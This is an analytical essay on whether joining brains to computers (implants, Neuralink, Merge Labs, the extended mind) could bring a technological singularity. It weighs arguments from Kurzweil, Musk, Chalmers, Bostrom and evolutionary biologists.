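Kurzweil bases his forecast on the neocortex, the outer part of a mammal's brain, which people use for language, planning and abstract thought. About two million years ago, our ancestors' foreheads grew and made room for more of it. In a passage from his 2024 book quoted in Goodreads' *The Singularity Is Nearer Quotes*, Kurzweil writes that this extra neocortex made us human, and that a similar leap in abstraction will probably follow when we can add more in the cloud, as simulated neurons running on remote computers. According to MIT Sloan, he expects this second expansion to have an even greater effect because the skull won't limit the new neocortex's size.

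He thinks this will happen in roughly the following steps:

1. By 2029, AI matches the most skilled people in most fields. PC Gamer quotes Kurzweil as allowing a few more years for some skills, such as writing Oscar-winning screenplays.
2. During the 2030s, AI becomes superintelligent and makes dramatic new interventions in the human body possible, according to the publisher's summary of Kurzweil's 2024 book.
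3. Nanobots, which are robots small enough to travel through the bloodstream, connect the brain to the cloud. ZME Science reports that they might enter through the capillaries, the body's smallest blood vessels.
4. By the late 2030s, people's thinking is largely nonbiological.
5. By 2045, people connected to the cloud are a million times as intelligent as they are today.

The last two steps require very fast growth. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings. If half of a person's thinking were nonbiological in 2038, the total would be only twice the biological part, and the other nineteen doublings would have to happen in seven years, or one about every four and a half months. If the share were 99.9 per cent, about ten doublings would remain, or one about every eight months. Kurzweil describes the millionfold increase sometimes as one in computing power and sometimes as one in intelligence,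 but a computer with twice the power needn't be twice as intelligent.

Kurzweil's 2024 book treats the merger of the brain with computing as the singularity itself, but his earlier definition was less closely tied to the brain. Answering questions about his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, he said the singularity would come when technical progress became too fast for unenhanced human intelligence to follow. He already gave the date as 2045, and predicted that the nonbiological intelligence created that year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence at the time he wrote. That prediction could come true even if nobody had connected a brain to a computer.

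In *We Are the Borg*, a review of Kurzweil's 2024 book in The American Scholar, the science writer Sam Kean doubts that people could think with computers that work so differently from brains. He takes an example from the book. When IBM's Watson beat two human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, it correctly identified the European Parliament as the body with 736 elected members, but its third guess was "universal suffrage". Kean suspects that connecting a brain to such a system might produce an incoherent jumble.

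One possible reply is that software could learn to translate between the brain and the computer. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) describes something like this for reading the brain, with AI that interprets what a person intends, adapts to that person and copes with noisy signals. This does not solve the separate problem of turning a computer's result into a thought in the brain.

In September 2026 Kurzweil became a product and vision adviser to Subsense, a Californian company that hopes to connect brains to computers without surgery. According to *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026), a user would inhale electrically charged nanoparticles, much like an allergy nasal spray, and the particles would travel into the brain. Magnetic coils in a cap would then control them to stimulate neurons in a chosen area or read neurons' activity. Subsense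 wants to start with medical uses such as Parkinson's disease. *Subsense* (Chowdhry, 2026) describes the company's longer-term aim as a consumer device for communicating, interacting with AI and entering digital environments.

Subsense (2026) connects this work to Kurzweil's 2003 suggestion that nanobots would be a better way to extend the brain than surgical implants. The company hasn't begun human trials. It is testing the parts separately and experimenting on mice, and the cap it showed in September was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil's decision to advise Subsense shows what he hopes the device will do, but it isn't evidence that the device will do so.

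### Keeping pace with AI

Musk's argument for Neuralink resembles Vinge's hope that amplified researchers could keep up with a runaway. In an interview for Axios' *Elon Musk*, he says humans became much smarter than other primates and pushed them into small habitats, and he thinks a much smarter AI might do the same to humans. He says Neuralink's long-term aim is a symbiosis with AI, so that governments and large companies don't have a monopoly on intelligence. In April 2026, he told a court that the company's goal was "AI safety", according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026).

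Musk gave a fuller version on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Elon Musk*). He argued that people reduce complicated ideas to a few words and listeners try to rebuild the ideas from them, and that both steps are slow and lose information. An AI might communicate at trillions of bits per second, he said, so even a friendly one would find a conversation with a person "like talking to a tree". He thought a faster connection would let people take part.

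He estimates that a person communicates less than one bit per second averaged over a day, because a day has 86,400 seconds and nobody produces that many tokens (words or pieces of words) in a day. He counts each token as one bit, but a word usually carries several, so his estimate is probably too low for a talkative person. Even a corrected estimate would be far below a trillion bits per second.

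A faster connection wouldn't by itself explain why an AI would want to involve people. Musk suggests that people might supply the will. He describes the cortex, the thinking part of the brain, as working largely to satisfy the limbic system, an older and less intelligent part that produces desires such as hunger. In his account, phones and computers form a third layer that serves the other two, and a superintelligent AI might serve human desires in the same way. The comparison shows that a more intelligent system can serve a simpler one, but the cortex and limbic system evolved together in one body, and they survive or die together. An AI connected to a brain need not have any such reason to serve its user.

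Neuralink's plans for the next few years are medical. *Elon Musk says Neuralink’s brain implants could help people with paralysis* (Priyadarshini, 2026) describes two products, Telepathy for people with paralysis and Blindsight for people who can't see. Musk told the podcast in 2024 that Neuralink should treat damaged nervous systems first, because a new device is risky and patients have the most to gain. But he wanted to give those patients faster communication than healthy people have, and thought an implant might reach a million bits per second in about five years. *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* (IBTimes UK) reports that Neuralink's president, DJ Seo, hopes to put an implant in an "otherwise healthy person" by 2030.

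The company has achieved much less. Its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down, received an implant in January 2024 that lets him move a cursor by thinking about it. The implant reads his intended movements but adds nothing to his memory or reasoning. In *The Merge*, Vance nevertheless presents it as the start of a fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

Sam Altman, a co-founder of Merge Labs, held a view similar to Musk's in a 2017 essay quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*. He guessed that humans could either start digital intelligence running and then fade away, or work out "what a successful merge looks like". Merge Labs announced $252 million in funding in January 2026. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley investors expect people to be willing, and perhaps compelled,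 to augment their brains once AI is advanced enough.

Another co-founder, Alex Blania, emphasizes danger less. In Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take On Fusing Humans*, he says people will need a way to use very capable AI to become more imaginative and understand more, and that a device for this is as important as artificial general intelligence itself. His colleague Sumner Norman thinks the technologies that restore lost abilities will eventually give people new ones.

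The founders plan to read brain activity with ultrasound, which reaches much deeper than today's electrodes and can pick out details about a tenth of a millimetre across. They would add proteins to neurons to make their activity easier to detect. The first version might sit just outside the membrane that covers the brain. Delivering the proteins would presumably require gene therapy, and according to Core Memory, no existing gene therapy could spread widely enough through the brain. Merge has announced no trial results, and Blania expects the work to take many years.

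### From better brains to a singularity

None of these people sets out the whole argument in steps, but it can be put together from what they say:

1. A brain can use computing joined to it as part of its own thinking.
2. With enough of this computing, the joined system would be more intelligent than any human.
3. Such systems would design better computers and better connections, producing still more intelligent systems, which would do the same again.
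4. Therefore, joining computing to the brain would bring a singularity.

Vinge supports the first premise with people's ability to learn, and Kurzweil supports the first two with the growth of the neocortex. Kurzweil's comparison is suggestive, but our ancestors' additional neocortex grew inside the head, with dense connections to the rest of the brain. Remote computing would have to communicate through whatever interface engineers could build. The second premise therefore depends on how much information the interface can carry, as well as on how much computing it connects to.

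Vinge supports the third premise with an analogy. Animals adapt to new problems mostly at the speed of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can imagine what would happen if they tried something. He argues that minds able to run such simulations even faster would speed up progress again, and he sees no reason why that progress shouldn't include making more intelligent minds. The analogy makes one large jump in speed plausible, but it doesn't show that each improvement would lead to at least one more of similar size, which a self-improvement loop requires.

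If their claims are true, the four views satisfy different definitions.

| View | Premises it relies on | Definitions it would satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1, 2 and 3 | Arrival of superintelligence, self-improvement loop, limit on prediction |
| Kurzweil | 1, 2 and 3, with separate AI doing much of the early work | Merger, arrival of superintelligence, self-improvement loop, and a limit on prediction for unenhanced people |
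| Musk | 1, and 2 as a goal | Merger, and arrival of superintelligence if people really do keep pace with a superintelligent AI |
| Founders of Merge Labs | 1 | Merger |

Vinge's definition requires only greater-than-human intelligence, so a mind joined to a computer would meet it even if it were only slightly better than the best human mind. Such a mind would fall far short of Chalmers's threshold for superintelligence. None of the four views meets the test for accelerating growth on its own. Even the doublings in Kurzweil's forecast would fail it if they came at a steady pace, because that would be ordinary exponential growth.

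Kurzweil expects superintelligent AI in the 2030s but a millionfold increase in people's own intelligence only by 2045. If a singularity is the arrival of superintelligence, then on his timetable it would start before the merger is complete, and possibly before the merger has begun. Musk also assumes that AI will surpass people, and he recommends brain-integrated computing as a way to avoid being left behind. This is a reason to want the technology, but it doesn't show that the technology would bring the singularity, because on this account AI brings it whether or not anybody has an implant.

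### Why a phone might not be enough

Most adults already carry a phone that stores information, does arithmetic and looks up answers for them. Musk says this makes them cyborgs, and Vinge's example of a person with a PhD and a workstation who could beat an intelligence test involved no implant. If adding computing to a person were enough for a singularity, phones should already have caused one.

The usual reply is that a phone is too slow and too separate from its owner's thinking. According to Oreskovic, Kurzweil told the Subsense event that external devices are a barrier to using the full power of AI, and that "ultimately we want to merge" the smartphone with the brain. Suppose a woman is reading a novel in a language she half knows and has to look up every tenth word. If each search takes fifteen seconds, she will have forgotten how the sentence began by the time she reaches the end. If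 the same dictionary could bring each meaning to mind in a fifth of a second, she could simply read the book.

In *Why I'm leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) imagines faster access to an AI assistant. She left OpenAI for Conduit, a company trying to turn thoughts into text with sensors outside the skull. In a scene set in 2027, she puts on a headband and reviews charts made by an AI. Every ten seconds, software turns her vague reactions into instructions, and the AI relabels a confusing chart or rewrites a paragraph that annoyed her. Later, while she makes coffee, a passing thought about the next day's lunch prompts the AI to start updating another chart. She calls the scene optimistic but highly plausible.

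Getting instructions out faster would save only a limited amount of time. If a scientist spends a fifth of her working day putting questions to a computer and reading the answers, cutting that time to zero would make her 1.25 times as fast, because she would still have to think for the other four fifths. In Bashkansky's scene, the AI does the work and the user still reads the results on a screen, so she gets help faster but is no better able to understand what the AI produces. Musk also concedes that slow communication may be useful, since putting an idea into a few words forces people to decide what matters most in it.

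The reply is more convincing when it is based on how closely the computer is joined to the brain. A scientist can store ten thousand experimental results on her laptop but can keep only a handful in mind at once. If she could recall any of them as easily as her own memories, she might notice a pattern she wouldn't have known to search for. A computer would have to put usable memories into her brain to make this possible, which only a cognitive implant or something more advanced could do. With a read-out implant, however fast, she would still have to look results up, much as she would on a very good phone.

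## The view that it would be a first stage or a detour

A cognitive implant might make someone more intelligent than anyone alive today, but she might not stay ahead for long. Chalmers thinks people with implants could start an intelligence explosion, but he expects minds with no brain tissue to overtake them, which would make brain-integrated computing a first stage. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) doubts that implants would take anyone that far, because engineers who could build a good enough implant could build an intelligent machine without the brain. On his view, brain-integrated computing would be a detour.

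### Enhanced people as a first stage

Most of Chalmers's 2010 argument concerns separate machines. He expects people to build AI about as intelligent as themselves first, then AI more intelligent than any human (AI+), and finally superintelligence. Enhancing the brain might let people skip the first step. Surgeons could implant computing that replaced or extended parts of the brain. A person could also use tools so sophisticated that she and the tools together would be far more capable than she is alone. This second idea draws on the extended mind thesis, which Chalmers and the philosopher Andy Clark proposed in 1998. It holds that tools outside the skull can be parts of a person's mind.

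Chalmers makes two stipulations to settle whether an enhanced person counts as AI+. He fixes the standard of human intelligence at its present level, so it doesn't rise as people improve, and he counts any mind with nonbiological parts as artificial. A woman whose implant made her more intelligent than everyone alive today would therefore be AI+, and so would a million other people who then got the same implant. The second stipulation doesn't cover a man who got the same intelligence from genetic engineering, because his mind would be wholly biological.

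The woman might enhance brains in ways nobody else would have thought of, and the people she enhanced might find better ways. An explosion could start like this. But Chalmers expects limits if everyone in the series keeps a biological core, meaning brain tissue that still takes part in the thinking. Neurons are slow, and the brain's architecture may restrict what it can think about.

According to Bostrom, a neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, while an ordinary microprocessor runs at about two billion cycles a second, ten million times faster. The brain makes up for this speed limit by doing many things at once, but in under a second it can't do much more than a hundred operations in sequence.

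Suppose a mathematician's implant suggests the steps of a proof and she takes one second to check each of them. A proof with a thousand steps would take her almost 17 minutes, even if the implant found every step instantly. An electronic mind with the same judgement, running a thousand times faster, would need one second. She could keep up by letting the implant check the steps too, but then her brain would contribute nothing to the proof. Chalmers expects the same choice on a larger scale, with people either "enhancing" the brain until nothing biological is left in it or designing wholly new minds. He therefore suspects that enhancement with a biological core is "at best a first stage in an intelligence explosion".

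The limit on architecture is harder to establish. Chalmers considers the possibility that the human mind is a local maximum, a design that no small change would improve even though some very different design would be better. He thinks this is less likely because minds can vary in so many ways. He adds that designers can switch directly to a very different design that looks promising, without going through small changes. Implants allow less of this freedom because whatever they add has to work with the existing brain.

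### Which implants could keep improving

Chalmers's argument for the step from AI to AI+ relies on what he calls an extendible method, a way of producing intelligence that people can easily improve and that yields more intelligent systems when improved. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible, since, as he points out, better sex does not lead to cleverer babies. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because past a certain point a better emulation is only more like the original brain. By contrast, programmers can improve almost any program, and can usually improve a learning algorithm and train it for longer.

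The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers wrote that his argument doesn't require such a method, because a small, finite amount of improvement is enough to get from human-level intelligence to something greater.

This test gives quite different results when applied to the five levels of integration. Engineers could spend decades improving a read-out implant, but even the best possible one would only convey exactly what its user meant. With it, Casey Harrell could talk as well as he did before he had ALS, but he would be no more intelligent than he was then. The best possible two-way implant would likewise make a robotic hand feel like a natural one. An implant that let people sense infrared light or magnetic fields would give them more to think about without making them better at thinking.

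Like a keyboard, a read-out implant connects its user to a computer that engineers can keep improving. The computer is the extendible part, and the implant is only one way of using it.

A manufacturer could improve the thinking of people with cognitive implants by updating the reasoning software, without another operation. How much their thinking could improve would depend on the brain. Bostrom puts the capacity of human working memory at four or five chunks of information, so a user whose implant supplied a hundred relevant facts might still be unable to consider them together. Unless the implant also enlarged her working memory, the improvements would soon stop helping, and she might pass the threshold for AI+ but get no further.

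Bostrom argues that the intelligence of a group depends on what its members can do and on how much effort it takes them to communicate. A larger group has more communicating to do, so linked brains may be hard to extend even though one can always add another person. Only the mostly-machine mind is clearly as extendible as a computer program, because most of it is software. This supports Chalmers's expectation that the biological core would be temporary, since engineers have less room to improve a mind the more of its thinking happens in the brain.

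### Why Bostrom thinks implants are a detour

Bostrom's doubts are about electrodes in the brain, and he has no general objection to making people more intelligent. He thinks that selecting embryos for intelligence over repeated generations in the laboratory could eventually produce at least weak forms of superintelligence.

Electrodes implanted in the brain can move, and patients can suffer infections, bleeding and a decline in their thinking. Bostrom describes a video of a man with Parkinson's disease who sits slumped in a chair, unable to move, until someone switches on his deep brain stimulator. He then gets up, walks across the room and does a pirouette. Yet in one study, patients with such implants did worse than a comparison group on verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory. Someone who can't otherwise move may well accept these harms, but a healthy person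 would want a very substantial benefit in return.

Raising intelligence with a brain implant would be difficult, because enhancement is harder than therapy. A cochlear implant sends the brain a kind of signal it already uses. An implant that raised intelligence would have to give the brain a new ability that the user couldn't get more easily another way.

People can usually get the same benefits from a computer outside the body. They can already use one through their eyes and hands, without surgery, and replace it whenever a better one comes out. Bostrom puts the retina's capacity at nearly 10 million bits per second, about ten times the figure Vinge had in mind for a link to the optic nerve. The visual cortex, a large part of the brain, is already very good at extracting meaning from what the eyes send it.

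Bostrom also argues that faster input would hardly speed up thinking. The plain text of a 100,000-word book is about five million bits, which a channel with the retina's capacity could carry in half a second. Most people would take six or seven hours to read it, and they would spend nearly all of that time making sense of the words. To shorten that time much, engineers would have to upgrade almost the whole brain, because almost all of it helps to make sense of things.

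A device that did this would be a "whole brain prosthesis", which Bostrom regards as another name for artificial general intelligence, a machine that can think about as wide a range of things as a person can. Anyone who had such a machine could run it outside the body instead of implanting it. Developing it as an implant would therefore require the same work as ordinary AI research, plus neurosurgery.

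The reasoning extends to linked brains. Computers can exchange files because they store data in standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing a concept, based on its owner's experiences. An interface between two engineers would have to find, in real time, which pattern of activity in one brain meant the same as a pattern in the other. Bostrom thinks this problem is probably AI-complete, meaning that solving it would require human-level AI. People already make their thoughts intelligible to one another by putting them into the shared symbols of a language.

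### How well the argument holds up

Of Bostrom's points, the one about surgical risk depends most on current technology. If ultrasound or inhaled particles could replace electrodes, healthy people would need much less persuading. Attitudes can also change quickly once something works. Bostrom reports that a few years before the first "test tube baby" was born in 1978, only 18 per cent of Americans said they would use in vitro fertilisation to treat infertility, and that 53 per cent said so shortly after the birth. But safer devices wouldn't answer the rest of his argument, because millions of people could wear a safe headband that did nothing for them that a phone couldn't.

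Enhancement may be closer to therapy than he suggests. A device that helped people with attention disorders to concentrate might help other people too, and the market for treatments could pay for much of the early development. Bostrom also discusses an experiment in which an implant helped rats remember which of two levers to press. The implant recorded from a dozen or two electrodes in one part of the hippocampus, a region important for memory, and a processor learned what signals that part normally sent to the next. When researchers blocked the natural connection, the implant could supply the signals instead. It also made healthy rats better at the task by sending an unusually clear version of the signals.

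The experiment shows that a small implant can raise an animal's performance above its natural level without replacing most of its brain. Bostrom asks how well the method would scale beyond two memories, whether it made the rats worse at unlearning the rule when it changed, and whether they would have needed it if they could write things down. The last question is the hardest for anyone who wants to sell a human version, since people can already write things down. The researchers also chose an easy place to start, because signals in that part of the hippocampus travel mostly in one direction, while other parts of the cortex contain complicated feedback loops. A 2026 essay, *Superintelligence Superintimate*, bases its case for AI-driven implants on medically supervised treatment and sets "speculative enhancement" aside.

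Another reply disputes the claim that eyes and hands are good enough. The eyes may be, but the hands are slow, and the retina's ten million bits per second don't help get information out of the brain. Bostrom anticipates this reply. He writes that an implant might pick up a person's inner speech, but that it would then do the same job as a microphone with speech recognition software. When he wrote, patients using implants could type only a few words a minute. Speech implants such as Harrell's are now faster, but healthy people can already talk without an implant.

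The microphone, however, only helps with thoughts that are already in words. An architect may picture a staircase in a moment and then take an hour to draw it, and an implant that read the picture could save most of that hour. It would have to interpret patterns specific to the architect's brain. Decoders already do a simple version of this by training on one user at a time, although nobody has built one that can read an imagined staircase. So the output reply weakens Bostrom's claim about eyes and hands, but the device it requires would be harder to build.

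Perhaps the device could be simple and the brain could do the adapting. An infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes without being programmed, and an adult's brain might learn to use a new stream of data the same way. Bostrom replies that if the brain can learn to read arbitrary patterns, one might as well present them to the eyes or ears. This seems right for most information, but it is less convincing for an implant that had to respond to a thought before its owner had finished thinking it, since looking at something takes time and attention.

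His last step, from a useful implant to a whole brain prosthesis, is the most open to question. It assumes that a computer would have to take over nearly all of the brain's work before the combination was much better than a person. But a hybrid could be the most capable mind available as long as its brain could do something important that computers could not. For some years, a competent chess player with a laptop could beat both grandmasters and much more powerful computers. Chess programs then improved until the human partner added almost nothing. The example supports a temporary lead for hybrids, but it also supports Bostrom, because those players used a screen and a keyboard rather than implants.

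Bostrom allows for a version of this. He treats the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as the skilled effort put into improving it, divided by its resistance to improvement, which he calls recalcitrance. He thinks the recalcitrance of brain-computer systems is very high at first, but writes that it "might plummet" if it somehow became easy to insert implants and integrate them closely with the cortex. Progress would then be about as hard as it is for AI, because most of the system's intelligence would eventually be in the computer.

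Even if the argument for a detour is correct, a short transitional stage could still matter a great deal, because whoever is most intelligent for even a few years could influence what comes afterwards. Bostrom thinks that more intelligent people would speed up the arrival of machine superintelligence and might also be better at foreseeing its risks and making it safe. Chalmers thinks that minds that grow out of human ones would probably keep basic human values, including the bad ones, which are at least familiar. They might then pass these values on to the minds they built.

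This argument requires brain-integrated computing to come before human-level AI. In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, which left plenty of time for implants to come first. AI has since advanced much faster than implants, and companies now plan to use it to interpret brain signals. Engineers may therefore solve Bostrom's AI-complete problem with AI they already have. In that case brain-integrated computing would be more a product of advanced AI than a route to it. Chalmers also allows for this order, and suggests that superhuman machines might enhance people because their designers had made them value doing so.

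### When the explosion would begin

Chalmers and Bostrom largely agree that the process would end with computers doing most or all of the thinking. They disagree about where it would begin, and so about whether a short period of enhanced people would be part of the singularity or come before it.

Suppose AI research had stalled for decades, and cognitive implants then made a group of engineers more intelligent than anyone alive today. The engineers improve one another's implants for five years and then build a machine as intelligent as an ordinary adult. The machine becomes superintelligent two years later.

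For Chalmers, the engineers were already AI+ when they got their implants. If each generation of minds helped to create a more intelligent one, the engineers were the first generation of an intelligence explosion that took seven years. Bostrom dates the takeoff from the moment a machine reaches the level of a typical adult, which he fixes at the abilities and tools of 2014 so that later improvements in people don't change the threshold. His takeoff lasts two years, and the engineers' five years come before it. He avoids the word "singularity", but his takeoff covers the same kind of event. For Vinge, the first day alone would have been enough, since he took superhuman intelligence to be the essence of the singularity.

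The two accounts also differ if the engineers never build the machine. In that case, Bostrom's takeoff hasn't begun. In his 2012 reply, Chalmers says that greater-than-human intelligence alone "falls short of a full singularity", which also requires a rapid rise to superintelligence. So nobody could tell during the first stage whether it was part of a singularity, because that would depend on what followed. A slow rise would not qualify either. Average IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and Chalmers calculates that three centuries of this would add 90 points. He thinks that would produce AI+ at best. Implants that improved people at a similar pace would leave them far short of superintelligence.

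The difference matters most for cognitive implants and linked brains, where the brain still does an essential part of the thinking. In a mostly-machine mind, the computer might match an ordinary adult even without the remaining brain tissue. Bostrom's takeoff would then also have begun, even though the machine was inside somebody's head.

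## The view that it would be a gradual change or a new level of organisation

Chalmers and Bostrom both ask how far an individual mind could improve, whether or not it includes a brain. Other writers think the individual mind is the wrong focus. Some say that people have long joined their minds to tools, so an implant would only continue a gradual change. Others think the important change would come if many brains and computers became parts of one larger system, which could happen without anyone becoming more intelligent.

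### A notebook as part of a mind

In the computer game Tetris, players fit falling shapes into gaps, and they can turn a shape in their heads or press a button to turn it on the screen. *The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) cites research by David Kirsh and Paul Maglio that found turning a shape by 90 degrees in the head takes about a second, while choosing the button and turning the shape on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of imagining the turn.

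Clark and Chalmers describe a future player whose neural implant can rotate shapes as fast as a computer can at the press of a button. Most people would count the implant's work as part of her thinking. If so, Clark and Chalmers argue, the same work should count when it happens on a screen. The screen's location outside her skull can't settle the question, because the dispute is about whether the skull matters. Clark and Chalmers's rule is that a process that would count as thinking if it happened in the head also counts when it happens elsewhere.

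Clark and Chalmers extend the rule to beliefs with a story about two people going to the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease, so he writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to the same place. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it, and Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened his notebook. A twin of Otto with an identical brain, whose notebook gave the address as 51st Street, would have a different belief and walk to a different street.

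Only some of the information a person can look up counts as belief. The entries in Otto's notebook qualify because he rarely acts without consulting them when they are relevant, can get at them easily, and trusts them automatically. He also consciously accepted each entry when he wrote it down, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition is necessary.

For most people, the phone numbers of close friends stored in a phone meet all four conditions. An answer that a chatbot has just composed doesn't, because the user has never accepted it before, and if she checks it she isn't trusting it automatically. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail too. They made an exception for someone unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting, and such people are now common.

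The best-known objection comes from the philosophers Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa, who say that being coupled to a mind is not the same as being part of one. A pencil may affect every line of a mathematician's reasoning, but it doesn't think. Clark replies that a single neuron doesn't think either, and that his claim is that the pencil or neuron contributes to the thinking of a larger system. Coupling keeps the notebook available to Otto, but its entries count as beliefs because they guide what he does.

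This answers the objection that the argument confuses being connected to a mind with being part of one, but it leaves open how closely something must resemble memory to play the same role. Inga's memory of the museum may come to mind when she passes a poster, and may change when she learns something new, whereas the entry in Otto's notebook stays the same until he rewrites it.

*From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration* (Shi, 2026) uses differences like these to test whether a computer has become part of someone's thinking. In the strongest sense, this requires information to pass both ways, last beyond the exchange, be available to different kinds of thinking and remain open to revision. Dependence is not enough, since a driver may be unable to manage without a navigation system that is still only an external support. Good evidence of integration would be that a woman's recollections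 changed the computer's record, and that the record in turn changed what she later recalled or inferred. Shi concludes that nobody has shown integration this deep between a person and an AI.

A cognitive implant might pass this test. If its memories came to mind unprompted, and its user could doubt them and connect them with others, they would work much more like Inga's memory than Otto's notebook. A read-out implant that let its user type notes on her phone would leave those notes as external as before. An implant might therefore mark the start of something new because of what it did, but not merely because it was surgically implanted.

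A tool can be part of a mind without being powerful. Clark and Chalmers imagine a woman, Lucy, whose biological memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain. She still believes what she remembers, though she may think less efficiently. This is a good reply to the objection that Otto's notebook is too slow to hold beliefs, but it doesn't help decide whether brain-integrated computing would bring superintelligence, for which speed and capacity matter a great deal.

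### Whether the merger has already begun

Altman wrote in 2017 that the merger of people and machines had started a few years earlier, with phones determining what people did and when, social media feeds how they felt, and search engines what they thought. He suggested that people had stopped using the word "singularity" partly because it implies a single moment, whereas the merger looked gradual. He thought it might eventually involve electrodes in the brain, or that everyone might just become close friends with a chatbot. *A World of Views* (2014) had already proposed replacing the word with the idea of a continuous process in which intelligence escapes the constraints of biology.

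The philosopher Émile Torres agrees that the merger is under way and wants people to resist it. In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, Torres (2026) reports asking a class of 350 university students whether they knew of a classmate who had used a chatbot to generate a whole assignment. Two thirds raised their hands. Torres says students who use chatbots this way are making AI part of their cognitive systems, and that losing it suddenly might feel like serious but reversible brain damage.

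We can't tell from the show of hands how many students did this, since a few well-known cases could account for most of the raised hands. Handing over a whole assignment also probably doesn't extend anybody's mind. Otto uses his notebook to decide where to walk, but a student who submits an essay she hasn't read has not used the chatbot to think about the subject, any more than if she had paid a friend to write it. A student who argued with the chatbot for an hour and changed her mind would be a better example of a merger.

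Torres distinguishes technologies that improve human life, such as pacemakers and cochlear implants, from a merger that would end with digital beings replacing people. The distinction is necessary because Torres also traces merging with technology back to the stone tools of *Homo habilis*. If stone tools count, the merger began about two million years before anyone proposed a singularity, and the fact that it has begun is not evidence of what will happen this century.

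Being gradual doesn't rule out a singularity either. Hyperbolic growth is smooth, and nobody living through its early stages would notice a break. But Altman's examples mostly show that computers influence people. They meet an easy version of the merger test without showing that anyone is becoming superintelligent. He does describe something like a self-improvement loop, in which AI affects people, people improve the AI, and the AI works out how to build better chips, but that loop doesn't require connecting anyone's brain to a computer.

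### When separate living things become one

Clark and Chalmers say that other people can also be parts of a mind. They mention the basketball coach John Wooden, who rarely remembered names. His wife, Nell, rarely forgot one, and she recognised people for him in crowded hotel lobbies. She was in effect his memory for names, but they were still two people. In biology, separate organisms have sometimes merged into one.

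Valentin Turchin, a physicist who wrote about cybernetics, called the emergence of a new level of organisation a metasystem transition. Sandberg explains that the new level of control does little more than coordinate the parts at first, and becomes more effective as the whole develops. The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen expects this to produce a global superorganism fairly soon. When people leave solutions where others can find them, the solutions spread, and some of them improve the medium they spread through. Heylighen compares this process to a model in which population and technology drive each other to grow hyperbolically. On this view, a link between brains would be another medium for spreading solutions, faster than print or the internet.

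Biologists have worked out stricter criteria. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry published a list of major evolutionary transitions, such as the origins of complex cells, multicellular bodies and insect colonies. Okasha notes in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* that they described a transition in two ways. One was a change in how information is stored and transmitted, which is why the list can include human language. The other was that things that once reproduced independently could afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole. Okasha keeps only the second description, because the events that fit it are similar enough that a single theory might explain them.

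West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, require this dependence and also a near absence of conflict within the group. They describe division of labour and communication as typical of how a loose group turns into a single individual. Together with the older idea about information, this gives four things to look for:

- The parts can no longer reproduce, or at least function, alone.
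- Something suppresses conflict among them.
- They divide the labour.
- Information passes between them, or down the generations, in a new way.

It is hard for a group to have both little internal conflict and members that depend on one another. Honeybees meet both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict in their colonies, but West and colleagues exclude them because their queens can still breed without workers or soldiers. Bees of the genus *Melipona* depend on one another but have too much conflict. Humans meet neither condition. Townsend, Ferraro and colleagues (2023), in *Human cooperation and evolutionary transitions in individuality*, emphasise what human groups share with bodies that evolved from single cells, including division of labour and communication. But a baker who quarrels with her town can move to another and raise children there, which a liver cell cannot do.

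### People and AI as one evolutionary unit

In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), the evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey applies these ideas to people and AI. He considers it highly improbable that human societies will become like beehives, but thinks a union between people and AI devices could begin easily. Suppose a law required everyone to carry such a device, which could be an ordinary phone, and required parents to copy the contents of theirs to their child's. The child would then inherit both genes and software, and natural selection could act on the pair.

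An experiment with bacteria shows how an outside rule can have this effect. Rainey's colleagues filled 60 small wells with equal numbers of two strains, one glowing red and the other green, so an even mixture looked yellow. Every 48 hours they chose 30 wells and used two samples from each to start 60 new wells. The green strain grew faster and had taken over every well after 35 rounds when they chose wells at random, but both strains survived when they chose the yellowest wells.

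The experimenters made selection act on the mixture even though neither strain needed the other. Rainey bases the claim that dependence would follow on theoretical models, not on the experiment. The timescale is also a problem for calling this a singularity. Thirty-five rounds took the bacteria 70 days, but 35 human generations of 25 years would take 875 years.

Companies could change faster. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, notes that businesses vary and compete but don't ordinarily reproduce. If an AI system held a company's routines, training methods and knowledge, the owners could copy it to a new town, where it would recruit staff. The new branch would resemble its parent, and competition could favour the systems that produced the most successful copies. These businesses would probably keep the employees who followed the AI's routines.

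People might not be in charge of the result. Complex cells came from a partnership between two microbes. One gave rise to the nucleus, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Rainey warns that humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position, even though they made the AI. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) adds that intelligent parts may be more useful to a group, but simple ones are easier to control, and that parts have repeatedly become simpler after transitions. A new level of organisation could therefore make individual people less capable.

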